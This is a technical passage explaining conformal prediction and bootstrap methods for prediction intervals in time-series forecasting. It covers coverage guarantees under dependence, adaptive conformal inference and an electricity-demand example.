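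Exchangeability enters only in step 2. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the network. A poor network has large calibration errors, so its band is wide, but the coverage guarantee still holds. The training data don't have to resemble the calibration data. As Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, it is enough for the calibration observations and the new one to be exchangeable given the training data. However, the operator must not use the calibration set to decide when to stop training or which architecture to keep, because this favours networks whose errors are small on the calibration evenings but not necessarily tonight.

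The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. If the errors are independent, coverage varies between sets of 19 errors with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, and about 8% of these sets give intervals that cover less than 80% of future outcomes. With 999 errors, the standard deviation falls to just under 1 point.

### Too few errors

With only eight calibration errors, k = ⌈0.9 × 9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth smallest error. An interval based on the largest of the eight would cover with probability 8/9, or 88.9%, which is below the 90% target. Only an infinite interval guarantees 90% coverage for every error distribution. A finite interval with guaranteed coverage of 1 − α requires n ≥ 1/α − 1, so a 90% interval needs at least 9 errors, a 95% interval 19 and a 99% interval 99.

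Forecasting software does not always enforce this limit. In *pyconformal*, Manokhin (2026) tested thirteen packages on independent data, where the guarantee must hold. Two forecasting libraries, statsforecast and mlforecast, calibrate on two past errors by default and return finite intervals labelled 90% without a warning. In the tests, these intervals covered 63–65% of outcomes. The basic split conformal routines of four general-purpose libraries met their target in every test.

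A subtler mistake is to use the ordinary 90th percentile of the errors instead of the kth smallest. In the example, the usual interpolation formula gives 1,106 MW instead of 1,210. Coverage drops to about 86% with n = 19 errors, by Manokhin's approximation, (1 + 0.9(n − 1))/(n + 1). The loss shrinks as n grows, to about 2 points at n = 50.

### Scores that let the width vary

Any function s(x, y) of the inputs and the outcome can serve as the score, and the band is the set of all y with s(x, y) ≤ q̂. The rank proof is the same for every score. Because the score strongly affects the band's size and shape, Angelopoulos and colleagues call choosing it the most important decision in applying the method.

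Absolute residuals give every forecast the same width. If the operator pools errors from all hours of the day, the result is the fixed band of the earlier example, which covers only half of the evening outcomes. A scaled score divides the residual by an estimate σ̂(x) of its typical size:

s(x, y) = |y − f̂(x)| / σ̂(x).

The interval is then f̂(x) ± q̂ σ̂(x). If σ̂ matches the standard deviations in the earlier example, q̂ is about 1.645 and the result is the hourly band.

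Calibration corrects the overall size of σ̂ but not its pattern. If σ̂ is half the correct value at every hour, the scores double, q̂ doubles, and the band is unchanged. If σ̂ is too small only in the evening, q̂ rises for all hours. Overall coverage remains 90%, but the evening intervals are too narrow and the others too wide.

Such mistakes in the pattern are likely with neural networks because σ̂ usually comes from a second model trained to predict the absolute residuals on the training data. If the network nearly reproduces its training data, these residuals contain little information about where new errors will be large. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, point out that q̂ must then be large to compensate, and the band adapts poorly.

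One can also estimate σ̂ from the residuals of the most similar past cases. A calibration case must not count among its own neighbours, because its own error would otherwise raise its σ̂ and make its score too small. Manokhin found this fault in two libraries. With five neighbours, coverage was 83.6% instead of 90%.

### Correcting a network's own quantiles

Conformalized quantile regression, which Romano and colleagues introduced, avoids training residuals by having the network output two quantiles instead of a point forecast. For a 90% interval, these are the 5% and 95% quantiles, L(x) and U(x). Training uses the pinball loss, which for the 95% quantile adds 0.95 for every MW that demand is above the network's output and 0.05 for every MW that it is below. The average loss is lowest when 5% of outcomes lie above the output.

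The raw interval from L to U adapts to the inputs but has no coverage guarantee. The correction uses the score

s(x, y) = max{L(x) − y, y − U(x)}.

The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, counted as negative when the outcome is inside. The final interval runs from L(x) − q̂ to U(x) + q̂, so a positive q̂ widens the raw interval and a negative one narrows it.

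If the raw interval for one calibration evening were 17,500 to 18,900 MW, demand of 19,080 MW would score 180 and demand of 18,600 MW would score −300. Suppose 15 of the 19 calibration outcomes fell inside their raw intervals and the other four scored 60, 110, 180 and 420. The raw intervals were too narrow, since they contained only 79% of outcomes. The 18th smallest score is 180, so tonight's raw interval of 17,200 to 19,000 MW widens to 17,020 to 19,180 MW. If the 18th smallest score had been −100, the interval would have shrunk to 17,300 to 18,900 MW.

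The correction adds the same number of megawatts to every interval that shares the calibration set. Adding 180 MW at each end widens tonight's raw interval of 1,800 MW by 20%, but would widen a night-time interval of 600 MW by 60%. The network's quantiles therefore still have to provide most of the adaptation in interval width.

Romano and colleagues compared the scores on eleven regression datasets with 20 random splits each. The table shows their average results for neural networks with nominal 90% intervals. Widths are relative to the mean absolute value of the outcome.

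| Method | Mean width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute residual | 2.16 | 89.9% |
| Scaled residual | 1.81 | 90.0% |
| Conformalized quantiles | 1.40 | 90.1% |
| Raw quantiles, no calibration | 1.49 | 88.5% |

The conformalized intervals were narrower than those from the raw quantile networks and contained the true value more often, even though the raw networks trained on all the available data and the conformal methods set half aside. Tuning the quantile levels by cross-validation before calibration partly explains this. Random splits make the data exchangeable, so the coverage figures don't show how well the methods would cover time series. The difference in width is more likely to hold for time series, because it reflects how well each score follows changes in the size of the noise.

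Theory supports the ranking for large samples. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (2019) proves that if the network's quantile estimates converge to the true quantiles, the corrected band converges to the ideal variable-width band, which has the right coverage for each input. A constant-width band generally does not have the right coverage for each input when the size of the noise varies, however good the point forecast is.

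The correction does not control which end the misses fall on. An operator buying reserve cares mainly about demand above the interval. Calibrating each end separately, at miscoverage α/2, limits misses at each end to 5%. For Romano and colleagues' networks, this raised the mean width from 1.40 to 1.58. It also requires more past errors, at least 19 for each end. If only the upper limit matters, the signed residual y − f̂(x) is a simpler score, which gives the upper limit f̂(x) + q̂ and no lower limit.

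### Full and cross-conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses each past observation either for training or for calibration. Full conformal prediction uses all of them for both. To decide whether 18,300 MW belongs in tonight's interval, the operator adds tonight's inputs to the training data with 18,300 MW as a provisional outcome, retrains the network, and computes the absolute residuals of all n + 1 observations. The value stays in the interval if its residual ranks no higher than ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. Because the provisional observation took part in training like the others, fitting the training data shrinks all the residuals alike, and the rank proof applies at the true value. (The training procedure must treat the observations symmetrically.)

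The operator has to repeat this for every candidate value. Testing 15,000 to 21,000 MW in steps of 10 MW takes 601 training runs for one hour of one day. For this reason, *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) rejects the method as unworkable for deep learning.

Cross-conformal prediction divides the data into K folds and trains K networks, each without one fold. It then compares each past observation with a candidate value for tonight, using the network that did not train on that observation. If that network missed the past observation by 400 MW and forecasts 17,800 MW for tonight, a candidate of 18,300 MW loses the comparison because it is 500 MW from the forecast, which is more than 400 MW. The prediction set contains all candidates that lose fewer than (1 − α)(n + 1) comparisons.

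The comparisons come from K different networks, so there is no single ranking for the proof to apply to. The guaranteed coverage is roughly 1 − 2α. With ten folds of 365 days and α = 0.1, the formula in Angelopoulos and colleagues gives a guarantee of 79.6%. They note that actual coverage is generally close to 1 − α.

The jackknife is a simpler method. It computes leave-one-out errors, like those in Wu and Politis's bootstrap, and adds their quantile to the forecast of a network trained on all the data. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017) warn in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* that the jackknife does not guarantee coverage in finite samples, and that even with unlimited data its coverage depends on the model meeting certain conditions.

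### Splitting a series in time order

With independent data, the operator can choose the calibration set at random. In a time series, a random split would put 6 p.m. in the calibration set and 5 and 7 p.m. of the same evening in the training set. Errors at neighbouring hours are correlated, so the network would learn something about the noise at 6 p.m., and its calibration errors would be smaller than its errors on future evenings. Cross-conformal folds have a related problem because all but one of the networks train on data from after the fold they are tested on.

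Forecasters therefore usually train on an early block and calibrate on the block that follows. This does not make the two blocks independent. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) notes that the first few calibration points may depend strongly on the trained model, because the model was trained on the observations just before them. A few such days matter little in a year-long calibration set.

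The operator can obtain errors under realistic conditions by replaying the past with a rolling origin. The network forecasts the next 24 hours from a given morning using only the data available then, the origin moves forward a day, and the network forecasts again. A year of this yields 365 errors at each of the 24 horizons. The half-width at each horizon is the 330th smallest absolute error for that horizon, since ⌈0.9 × 366⌉ = 330. Each horizon corresponds to a fixed hour because every forecast starts at the same time of day, so the evening gets its wider intervals even with the simplest score.

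A forecast can be scored only once its horizon has passed, so for week-ahead forecasts, the newest error in the pool comes from a forecast at least a week old. If the operator also retrains the network during the replay, the errors come from different versions of the network, and the rank proof no longer applies directly.

Calibrating on the most recent data makes the errors as relevant as possible to the near future, but that period may be unrepresentative. Stocker and colleagues describe a temperature forecaster calibrated on a long mild period just before a heat spike. Its calibration errors are small, so its intervals are too narrow when the heat arrives. If electricity demand is harder to forecast in summer, errors from April and May would give too narrow a band for July. Calibrating on a full year covers every season, but the band then adjusts slowly to change. Moving the calibration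 window forward each day replaces old errors with new ones, but, as *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (2025) stresses, a recent window does not make the errors exchangeable. The next two sections cover how much dependence can reduce coverage and how adaptive methods respond.

An operator that forecasts several zones must also decide whether to pool their errors. *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (2025) describes both using a single threshold for all series and using one for each. Pooling New York's eleven zones would give eleven times as many errors for setting the threshold, but less than eleven times the information, because a heat wave affects many zones at once. Pooling absolute residuals would also give a small zone a band as wide in megawatts as New York City's. Scaling the errors by each zone's typical demand would reduce that problem.

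### The cost of withholding recent data

Withholding data from training increases the estimation error, and calibration turns this loss into extra width instead of missing coverage. Zhai and colleagues bound the loss for a band of constant width. Compared with the ideal constant-width band around the true median, the width is wrong by at most

2E + 2D,

where E is the largest error in the network's estimate of the median and D is the error in the calibration quantile that would remain even if the network knew the true median. If E is 100 MW and D is 60 MW, the width is wrong by at most 320 MW. Moving data from calibration to training tends to reduce E and increase D.

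The demand example suggests that a second year of data is better used for training than for calibration. If evening errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 741 MW, calibrating on 365 evenings leaves a standard error of about 56 MW in the half-width. Adding a second year would reduce this only to about 40 MW and leave the network with a year less of training data. Lei and colleagues likewise suggest that complex models may benefit from using more than half of the data for training.

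In a time series, the withheld data are also the most recent. If large data centres connected to the grid last year, a network trained only on earlier data will not account for their demand. After calibration, the operator could retrain the network on all the data and keep the old q̂. The new network will probably make smaller errors, so the band will probably be a little too wide, but the guarantee no longer holds because q̂ was calculated from the old network's errors.

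Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026), in *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*, propose a method that holds no data out of training. The current network forecasts each new observation before training on it, and the forecast's error serves as a calibration score. For tonight's interval, every earlier version of the network also forecasts tonight's value. As in cross-conformal prediction, the method compares each candidate value's error under each version with that version's error on the observation that came next at the time. The interval again consists of the candidates whose error is larger in fewer than (1 − α)(n + 1) comparisons.

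For exchangeable data, the method covers the true value with probability at least 1 − 2α, whatever the training procedure, and the guarantee approaches 1 − α if the network changes little as it learns. The operator's network trains on every observation, but the comparisons still use early versions of it. A version from before the data centres arrived would forecast too low a value for tonight and count against the higher values that are now plausible.

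## What each method guarantees when data are dependent

The coverage proof for split conformal prediction, which is based on ranks, assumes that the next forecast error is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors. Given the recent errors in a time series, this is usually false, because a run of large errors is probably followed by another large one. But marginal coverage averages over all possible histories, and the ranks can still be nearly uniform on average.

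### The mixing bound for split conformal prediction

The β-mixing coefficient β(τ) measures how much dependence remains across a gap of τ observations. It compares the joint distribution of the series before and after the gap with the distribution the two parts would have if they were independent. The coefficient is the total variation distance between these distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If β(10) = 0.01 for daily data, treating the two sides of a ten-day gap as independent changes no probability by more than 1 percentage point.

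Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, prove that for a stationary β-mixing series the coverage of split conformal prediction is at least

1 − α − ε_cal − δ_cal − ε_train.

- ε_cal is the calibration error. It limits how far the share of calibration scores below a threshold can be from the true probability of a score below it.
- δ_cal is the probability that the calibration error exceeds this limit.
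- ε_train is the dependence that remains between the training data and the outcome being forecast. It equals β at the distance between them, so a year of calibration data in between usually makes it negligible.

None of the three terms depends on how good the network is. The proof bounds ε_cal by splitting the calibration set into blocks and treating alternate blocks as nearly independent. Strong dependence requires long blocks, so there are fewer of them and ε_cal is larger. The blocks appear only in the proof, so the user doesn't have to choose a block length.

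The bound is pessimistic even for independent errors, where ε_cal = √(ln(2/δ_cal)/(2n)). With n = 365 calibration errors and δ_cal = 0.01, ε_cal is 8.5 percentage points and the guaranteed coverage of a 90% interval is 80.5%. A refinement raises this to 83.9%, which is still below the 90% guaranteed by the rank proof.

Barber and Pananjady obtain a tighter bound in *Predictive inference for time series*. In their initial simulation, each error was the sum of t + 1 consecutive draws of normal noise, so errors more than t steps apart were independent. The loss of coverage looked proportional to t/n, whereas the leading term in the earlier bound is of order √(t/n). For t = 10 and n = 365, t/n is 2.7% and √(t/n) is 16.6%.

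The proof compares two versions of the series of scores, each missing τ consecutive scores. The first ends with the new score. The second swaps the blocks before and after the gap, so that the kth score comes last. The switch coefficient is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two versions. If it is small on average over k, the new score relates to the others much as a randomly chosen earlier score does, and its rank is nearly uniform. Leaving out τ scores changes a rank by at most τ places, which lowers coverage by at most τ/(n + 1).

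In a stationary β-mixing series, the switch coefficient is at most 2β(τ) if the forecaster learned from separate data. When the training data come from the same series, the first calibration scores may depend strongly on the network, so the proof sets aside the first τ₀ of them. For a network that takes the last L observations as input, the loss of coverage is then at most

(τ + ατ₀ + L)/(n − τ₀ − L + 1) + 2β(τ) + 2β(τ₀).

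This bound holds for every permitted τ and τ₀, so the guarantee uses the pair that makes the bound on the loss smallest. Larger gaps reduce the β terms but increase the fraction. Suppose the network takes a week of daily data as input, the calibration set covers 365 days, and the dependence halves with each extra day, so β(τ) = 0.5^τ. The best choice is then τ = 9 and τ₀ of about 12, which limits the loss to 5.4 points and guarantees coverage of 84.6%. With ten years of calibration data, the loss would be at most 0.6 points.

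Without further assumptions, the bound is within a constant factor of the best possible. For 90% intervals and a forecaster trained on separate data, Barber and Pananjady show that some stationary series have a coverage loss of at least 22.5% of the bound. They also prove a matching upper limit on coverage, so dependence cannot make the intervals far too wide either.

The interval depends on the data only through the scores, so only dependence among the scores matters. In the coin-flip series from the first section, each value determines all earlier ones and β never fades. But a forecaster that used the true rule would make errors that depend only on the latest coin flip. These errors are independent, so their switch coefficients are zero and the interval loses no coverage.

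The operator cannot compute the bound in practice, because β(τ) depends on the joint distribution of the entire past and future. The bound explains why split conformal prediction often works on time series, but it does not give a corrected band width.

The guarantee also remains an average over histories. For an actual run of forecasts, Oliveira and colleagues bound the share of outcomes covered, with high probability, but the bound has a further slack term that shrinks only as the run gets longer. The bound therefore allows poor years like those in the New York record.

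### Why the bound offers little protection against distribution shift

The slack terms measure dependence, but the distribution of a series can change even if its values are independent. Suppose the network's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 300 MW, so that a half-width of 493 MW covers 90% of outcomes. New data centres then raise demand 440 MW above what the network expects. Coverage falls to 57%, although every mixing coefficient is zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a stationary series, but more calibration data from before the change would not help.

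The bound in terms of switch coefficients does not need stationarity. However, each coefficient is at least as large as the distance between the distributions of an old score and tonight's score. After a large break, all the coefficients are large, so the guaranteed coverage falls. The bound still holds, but it does not help an operator who does not yet know that the break has happened.

Stocker and colleagues conclude that split conformal prediction loses little coverage on stationary, weakly dependent series and that the real problem is distribution shift. Their example is a website whose traffic permanently triples after a viral video, which makes errors from earlier months useless for calibration. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) found that split conformal prediction lost substantial coverage in simulations with sudden changes and gradual drift, while a version that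 weights past errors stayed closer to the target. The next section covers such weights and adaptive conformal inference, whose long-run coverage requires no assumption about the data.

### Block permutation

Full conformal prediction relies on every reordering of the data being equally likely. In *Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning*, Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2018) use only reorderings that move whole blocks of consecutive observations, which preserves the dependence within each block.

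As in full conformal prediction, the operator adds a candidate value for tonight to the data, retrains the network, and computes a score from the last residual. The operator then rotates the series as if it were a ring, one block at a time, and recomputes the score after each rotation. The candidate stays in the prediction set if more than a share α of the rotations, including the original order, give a score at least as large as the original order's. With 99 past evenings, tonight, and blocks of one day, there are 100 rotations, so a 90% set contains the candidates for which more than ten rotations meet this condition.

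If the order of the training data does not affect the fitted model, rotating the data by single days only brings each residual to the end in turn, so the prediction set is the same as in full conformal prediction. However, exact coverage now requires only that rotations leave the distribution of the data unchanged. A stationary series nearly satisfies this condition, but the condition fails where a rotation joins the last observation to the first, as in a block bootstrap.

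For such series, the method has approximate coverage under two conditions. The true errors must be strongly mixing, which is weaker than β-mixing, and the scores from the fitted model must be close to those that the true rule would give. The difference from nominal coverage is at most

6δ₁ + 4δ₂ + 2D(δ₂ + 2√δ₂) + γ₁ + γ₂.

δ₁ bounds the difference between the distribution of the true scores over the rotations and their actual distribution, δ₂ bounds the error in the scores from imperfect fitting, and D is the maximum density of the true score. The γ terms are the probabilities that the δ₁ and δ₂ bounds fail.

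All of these terms shrink as the series grows if the network converges to the true rule. But the bound is loose. With normal noise, a fitting error of just 1% of the noise's standard deviation adds more than 30 percentage points to it. The theorem therefore shows that coverage approaches the target, but it gives no useful minimum coverage for a year of data.

Actual coverage can be much better than the guarantee. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated regressions with 100 inputs and autocorrelated errors, using series of 100 and 200 observations. Coverage of nominal 90% intervals stayed close to 90% across a wide range of autocorrelations and fell short only when autocorrelation was very high. They tested a linear model that selects a few of the inputs, not a neural network.

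Their theory also covers split conformal prediction as the special case in which the rotations involve only the calibration set. For marginal coverage, the mixing bound is more useful with neural networks because it does not require the network to converge.

### EnbPI's coverage theorem

*Conformal prediction for time series* (Xu and Xie, 2020) introduced EnbPI, which forecasts each training observation using only the members of a bootstrap ensemble that did not train on it. It then adds quantiles of the latest T residuals to the ensemble's forecast. The paper's theorem relies on two assumptions and concerns coverage given the inputs x, which is stronger than marginal coverage.

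1. The outcomes follow Y = f(X) + ε, and the last T + 1 errors ε are independent with the same distribution, whose distribution function has a slope of at most M.
2. The forecasts are within δ of the true rule f, both for tonight and on average over the training data (as a root mean square).

Coverage given x then differs from 1 − α by at most

12√(ln(16T)/T) + 4(M + 1)(δ^(2/3) + δ).

The first term comes from estimating the error distribution with T residuals, and the second comes from using an imperfect network. If δ shrinks to zero as T grows, coverage given the inputs approaches the target. Xu and Xie cite a result that δ shrinks faster than T^(−1/4) for smooth rules and suitable neural networks. If the network just reproduces its training data, neither δ nor the bound shrinks.

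The first assumption concerns only the errors, so demand itself can have trends and seasons if the network follows them. But it requires the noise to have the same distribution at every hour, which is false in the running example.

Like the bound for block permutation, this one is too loose to use directly. With a year of hourly residuals (T = 8,760), the first term alone is 44 percentage points, even for a perfect network. It falls to 5 points only with nearly a million observations, more than a century of hourly data. Xu and Xie describe the bound as a worst case. They also apply the theorem to split conformal prediction, with T equal to the size of the calibration set.

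The paper also extends the result to strongly mixing errors, with a first term that shrinks more slowly, roughly as T^(−1/3). Coverage given the inputs is then a weaker guarantee than coverage given the full history. Suppose the errors are normal and follow an autoregression with coefficient 0.6, as in one of its test series. After an error two standard deviations above zero, a 90% interval centred on f contains the next outcome only 71% of the time. A guarantee of coverage given the inputs allows this if the inputs do not reveal the last error.

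### Why no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution

Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk (2012) and by Lei and Wasserman (2014). Suppose a method has coverage of at least 1 − α given X = x, for every distribution of the data and practically every x. Then, under every distribution, its prediction sets have infinite expected length at practically every x that has zero probability of occurring exactly. Every value of a continuous input, such as temperature, has zero probability. The theorem is about independent observations, but these are a special case of a time series, so the result also applies to any method that guarantees this coverage for all time series.

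The data contain almost no information about any one precise situation. For example, a combination of temperatures that occurs on one day in a million has about a 0.4% chance of appearing in ten years of daily data. If demand on those days were equally likely to be anywhere in a range 1,000,000 MW wide, and everything else were unchanged, a method with 90% conditional coverage would have to output a set that covers at least 900,000 MW of that range on average on those days.

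The operator's data would almost always look the same in the ordinary world as in the second world, so the method must output nearly the same sets in both. Their expected length is at least 896,000 MW. Since the range in the second world can be arbitrarily wide, the expected length must be infinite.

Requiring coverage only within large groups helps little. Suppose a method must cover 90% of outcomes within every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. An interval with 99% marginal coverage achieves this, because even if all its misses fell in one such group, they would be at most 10% of that group. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can meet this requirement with intervals that are meaningfully shorter on average. For normal errors, a 99% interval is 57% wider than a 90% one.

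The problem becomes manageable when the user chooses a limited set of groups in advance. For example, the operator can calibrate evening forecasts on evening errors alone. Oliveira and colleagues extend their mixing bound to such groups, but the slack in the bound grows as the groups become rarer.

### What asymptotic conditional validity means for the bootstrap

A bootstrap interval is asymptotically conditionally valid if

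P{Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C | Y₁, …, Yₙ} → 1 − α

in probability as n grows. The probability on the left is for tonight's outcome given the history that the operator has actually observed. It varies from one history to another, and the definition requires it to be close to 1 − α for nearly all of them once n is large.

Wu's theorem for neural networks is of this kind. It assumes that the noise has the same distribution whatever the history, so an interval of fixed shape around f(history) is correct for every history. If the network converges to f, its residuals approach the true noise, and the simulated outcomes have the right distribution. EnbPI's theorem relies on much the same argument.

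Neither theorem contradicts the impossibility result, because neither applies to every distribution. In the proof's second world, the spread of demand jumped at one exact combination of temperatures. A smooth rule with the same noise everywhere rules out such jumps, so the network can learn about a situation it has never seen from similar ones.

The bootstrap guarantee also holds only as the number of observations goes to infinity. The theorem does not give the number needed in practice, which depends on the unknown process. For Wu's series with five lags, 500 observations were not enough.

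More data may never help if the model class is wrong. In the running example, a bootstrap that draws from one pool of residuals would converge to the fixed band, which is too narrow in the evening.

Conformal intervals have the same weakness in their conditional coverage. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) illustrates this by fitting a straight line to data that follow a sine curve, and to linear data whose noise varies in size. As the sample grows, coverage at a given input converges to a value that can be far from the target. Lei and colleagues stress that the marginal guarantee for independent data still holds, whereas a bootstrap that relies on the wrong model can lose both marginal and conditional coverage.

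### Coverage given the observed data, with a margin of safety

As the sample grows, coverage given the observed data can approach the target yet still be slightly too low in about half of samples. Zhang and Politis (2021), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees*, prove this for the residual bootstrap in linear regression with independent errors. In a large sample, the estimated width is about as likely to be too small as too large.

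They therefore want coverage given the observed data to approach 1 − α, and the probability that this coverage is at least 1 − α to approach a user-chosen level 1 − γ. They call this second probability the guarantee level.

Suppose the noise is normal with a known standard deviation of 300 MW, and the estimation error has a standard deviation of 30 MW. The classical 90% interval then extends 496 MW either side of the forecast and covers exactly 90% of outcomes on average over data sets. But it covers at least 90% in only 68% of data sets, those where the estimation error is within one standard deviation of zero. Widening the interval to 500 MW either side raises that share to 90%. For other error distributions, Zhang and Politis find the extra width by resampling.

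They also measured the guarantee level of existing methods, using simulated linear regressions with normal errors and nominal 95% intervals. The table gives the share of data sets for which coverage was at least 95%.

| Method | n = 100 | n = 400 | n = 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual bootstrap | 23.6% | 36.6% | 42.6% |
| Bootstrap with predictive residuals | 80.6% | 64.2% | 54.4% |
| Full conformal | 44.2% | 24.9% | 12.4% |
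| Split conformal | 80.7% | 62.8% | 42.6% |
| Jackknife | 53.0% | 53.8% | 54.4% |

The last figure for split conformal prediction may be a misprint, because it is identical to the residual bootstrap's and the coverage percentiles reported beside it imply a share of about 50%. The high shares at n = 100 partly reflect very wide intervals. Split conformal coverage was above 97.7% for more than half of the data sets.

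Full conformal prediction did worst in the largest sample, where its typical coverage was about 94%. This seems to conflict with its guarantee of 95% coverage on average. The gap may arise because the guarantee averages over new inputs while the experiment measures coverage with the inputs fixed, or because the software tests only a finite grid of candidate values.

A conformal user can get a similar margin of safety by choosing a higher rank. With 365 independent calibration errors, using the 337th smallest instead of the 330th gives at least 90% coverage for nine calibration sets out of ten. This follows from a binomial calculation that holds at this sample size for any continuous error distribution. If the errors are normal, the higher rank widens the interval by about 6%. The coverage is still an average over inputs, whereas Zhang and Politis's guarantee is for one particular input. Their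 theory covers only linear models with independent errors, so it does not extend to a neural forecaster.

### The model-free bootstrap and conformal prediction

Wang and Politis (2021), in *Model-free Bootstrap and Conformal Prediction in Regression*, compare the two approaches. The model-free bootstrap estimates the whole distribution of outcomes for each input, without assuming that the outcome is a rule plus noise of fixed distribution. It then replaces each observed outcome with its percentile in that distribution. For instance, if the estimate gives an 80% chance that demand is below 18,600 MW, demand of 18,600 MW becomes 0.80. If the estimates are right, the percentiles are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the inputs. The method resamples the percentiles, converts them back into outcomes, and re-estimates the distribution on each artificial data set.

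Distributional conformal prediction uses the same percentiles and scores each outcome by how far its percentile is from 0.5. The comparison also includes the simplest option, which uses the estimated distribution's quantiles as if they were exact.

For independent data, Wang and Politis prove that all three methods are asymptotically conditionally valid and that none has a conditional guarantee in finite samples. They argue for the bootstrap because its intervals are pertinent, meaning that they reproduce the estimation error as well as the noise. They prove that this gives the bootstrap better conditional coverage than the simple quantiles, but they rely on simulations to compare it with conformal prediction.

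An advocate of conformal prediction can answer that the central claim is empirical, because pertinence holds only in the limit and does not guarantee any particular coverage with the data at hand. Conformal prediction has a finite-sample guarantee for independent data, though only for marginal coverage. Calibration errors on held-out data also include estimation error, so conformal prediction does not need to simulate it.

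Calibration errors include the estimation error typical of past inputs, but that is probably too small for an unusual input such as the hottest day in a decade. The bootstrap can in principle widen the interval for that day, while conformal prediction can do so only if its score accounts for the increase in error. The bootstrap's advantage depends on how well its artificial data reproduce the network's errors in unfamiliar conditions.

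Dai, Wu and Politis (2026), in *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, extend both methods to stationary series in which the next value depends only on the last p values. Their conformal method adds a candidate for the next value to the series, re-estimates the conditional distributions, and keeps the candidate unless its percentile is unusually far from 0.5. They prove a finite-sample bound on marginal coverage under β-mixing and show that coverage given the latest values approaches the target. They note that the model-free bootstrap, which they also developed, has no finite-sample results.

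The conformal bound, unlike the mixing bound for split conformal prediction, depends on the error of a kernel estimate of the conditional distribution. With the recommended amount of smoothing, this error shrinks as N^(−2/(4+p)), apart from constants and a logarithm, where N is roughly the length of the series and p is the number of lags. For ten years of hourly data, this factor is 0.01 with one lag and 0.44 with 24 lags. The theory therefore guarantees little for a forecaster that uses a full day of demand as input.

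Dai and colleagues also prove conditional validity for some series that are not mixing, if series whose dependence ends after m steps can approximate them closely. Their example is an autoregression driven by coin flips, like the one in the first section. It can be approximated this way, but it violates their assumption that the next value has a positive density everywhere.

### The guarantees side by side

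In the table, "any n" means an explicit bound holds for a finite sample, even if it is loose. "Converges" means the fitted model approaches the true rule or distribution as the sample grows.

| Method | Guaranteed coverage | Averaged over | Sample size | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | At least 1 − α | Histories and inputs | Any n | Exchangeable scores |
| Split conformal, dependent data | At least 1 − α minus slack | Histories and inputs | Any n | Stationary, β-mixing series; any network |
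| Block permutation | Close to 1 − α | Histories and inputs | Any n, but very loose | Stationary, strongly mixing errors; model converges |
| EnbPI | Close to 1 − α given the inputs | Outcomes with those inputs | Any n, but very loose | Independent or strongly mixing errors with one distribution; model converges |
| Distributional conformal for Markov series | Close to 1 − α; also given the latest values in the limit | Histories; then outcomes after those values | Any n for the first, limit for the second | Stationary, β-mixing series with p lags; kernel estimate converges |
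| Wu's bootstrap without refitting | Approaches 1 − α given the history | Outcomes after that history | Limit only | Smooth rule, independent noise with one distribution, mixing; network converges |
| Model-free bootstrap for Markov series | Approaches 1 − α given the latest values | Outcomes after those values | Limit only | Stationary, mixing series with p lags; kernel estimate converges |
| Zhang and Politis's bootstrap | Approaches 1 − α given the data, and is at least 1 − α with chosen probability | Outcomes for one input; the probability is over data sets | Limit only | Linear model, independent errors |

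## How bands adapt to recent errors and to similar past situations

A band can adapt by widening after misses and narrowing after a run of hits, or by giving more weight to past errors made in conditions like the present ones. The demand example needs both. If new data centres make every forecast too low, misses are the first sign of the change. But errors are larger every evening, so the operator can allow for them before any miss.

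### Adjusting the level after each hit or miss

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), the method of Gibbs and Candès, replaces the fixed miscoverage level α with a level αₜ that changes after every forecast:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ).

Here missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and the user chooses the step size γ. The interval at time t uses the 1 − αₜ quantile of the past scores, so a lower αₜ gives a wider interval.

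Suppose the target miss rate is α = 0.1 and the step size is γ = 0.05. Each hit then raises the level by 0.005, and each miss lowers it by 0.045. The table shows the 6 p.m. forecast over five evenings, using half-widths computed from a long record of normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 741 MW.

| Evening | Level αₜ | Half-width | Absolute error | Result | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
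| 1 | 0.100 | 1,219 MW | 1,400 MW | miss | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 1,422 MW | 1,600 MW | miss | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 1,909 MW | 900 MW | hit | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 1,802 MW | 2,000 MW | miss | −0.030 |
| 5 | −0.030 | infinite | any | hit | −0.025 |

When the level is below zero, the interval is infinite and always contains the actual value, so the level rises by 0.005 each evening. The operator gets seven infinite intervals, on evenings 5 to 11, before the level is positive again. On evening 12 the half-width is 2,080 MW.

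A smaller step size avoids such jumps but makes the interval adapt slowly. With the γ = 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the first miss would have widened the interval by only 16 MW on either side. In the earlier example, data centres raise demand 440 MW above the forecast when errors have a standard deviation of 300 MW, and the miss rate jumps from 10% to 43%. To bring it back to 10% with the old scores, the level must fall to about 0.006. Getting the miss rate down to even 20% takes roughly 80 forecasts with γ = 0.005 and about eight with γ = 0.05. But with γ = 0.05, the right level is so close to zero that almost every further miss produces a run of infinite intervals.

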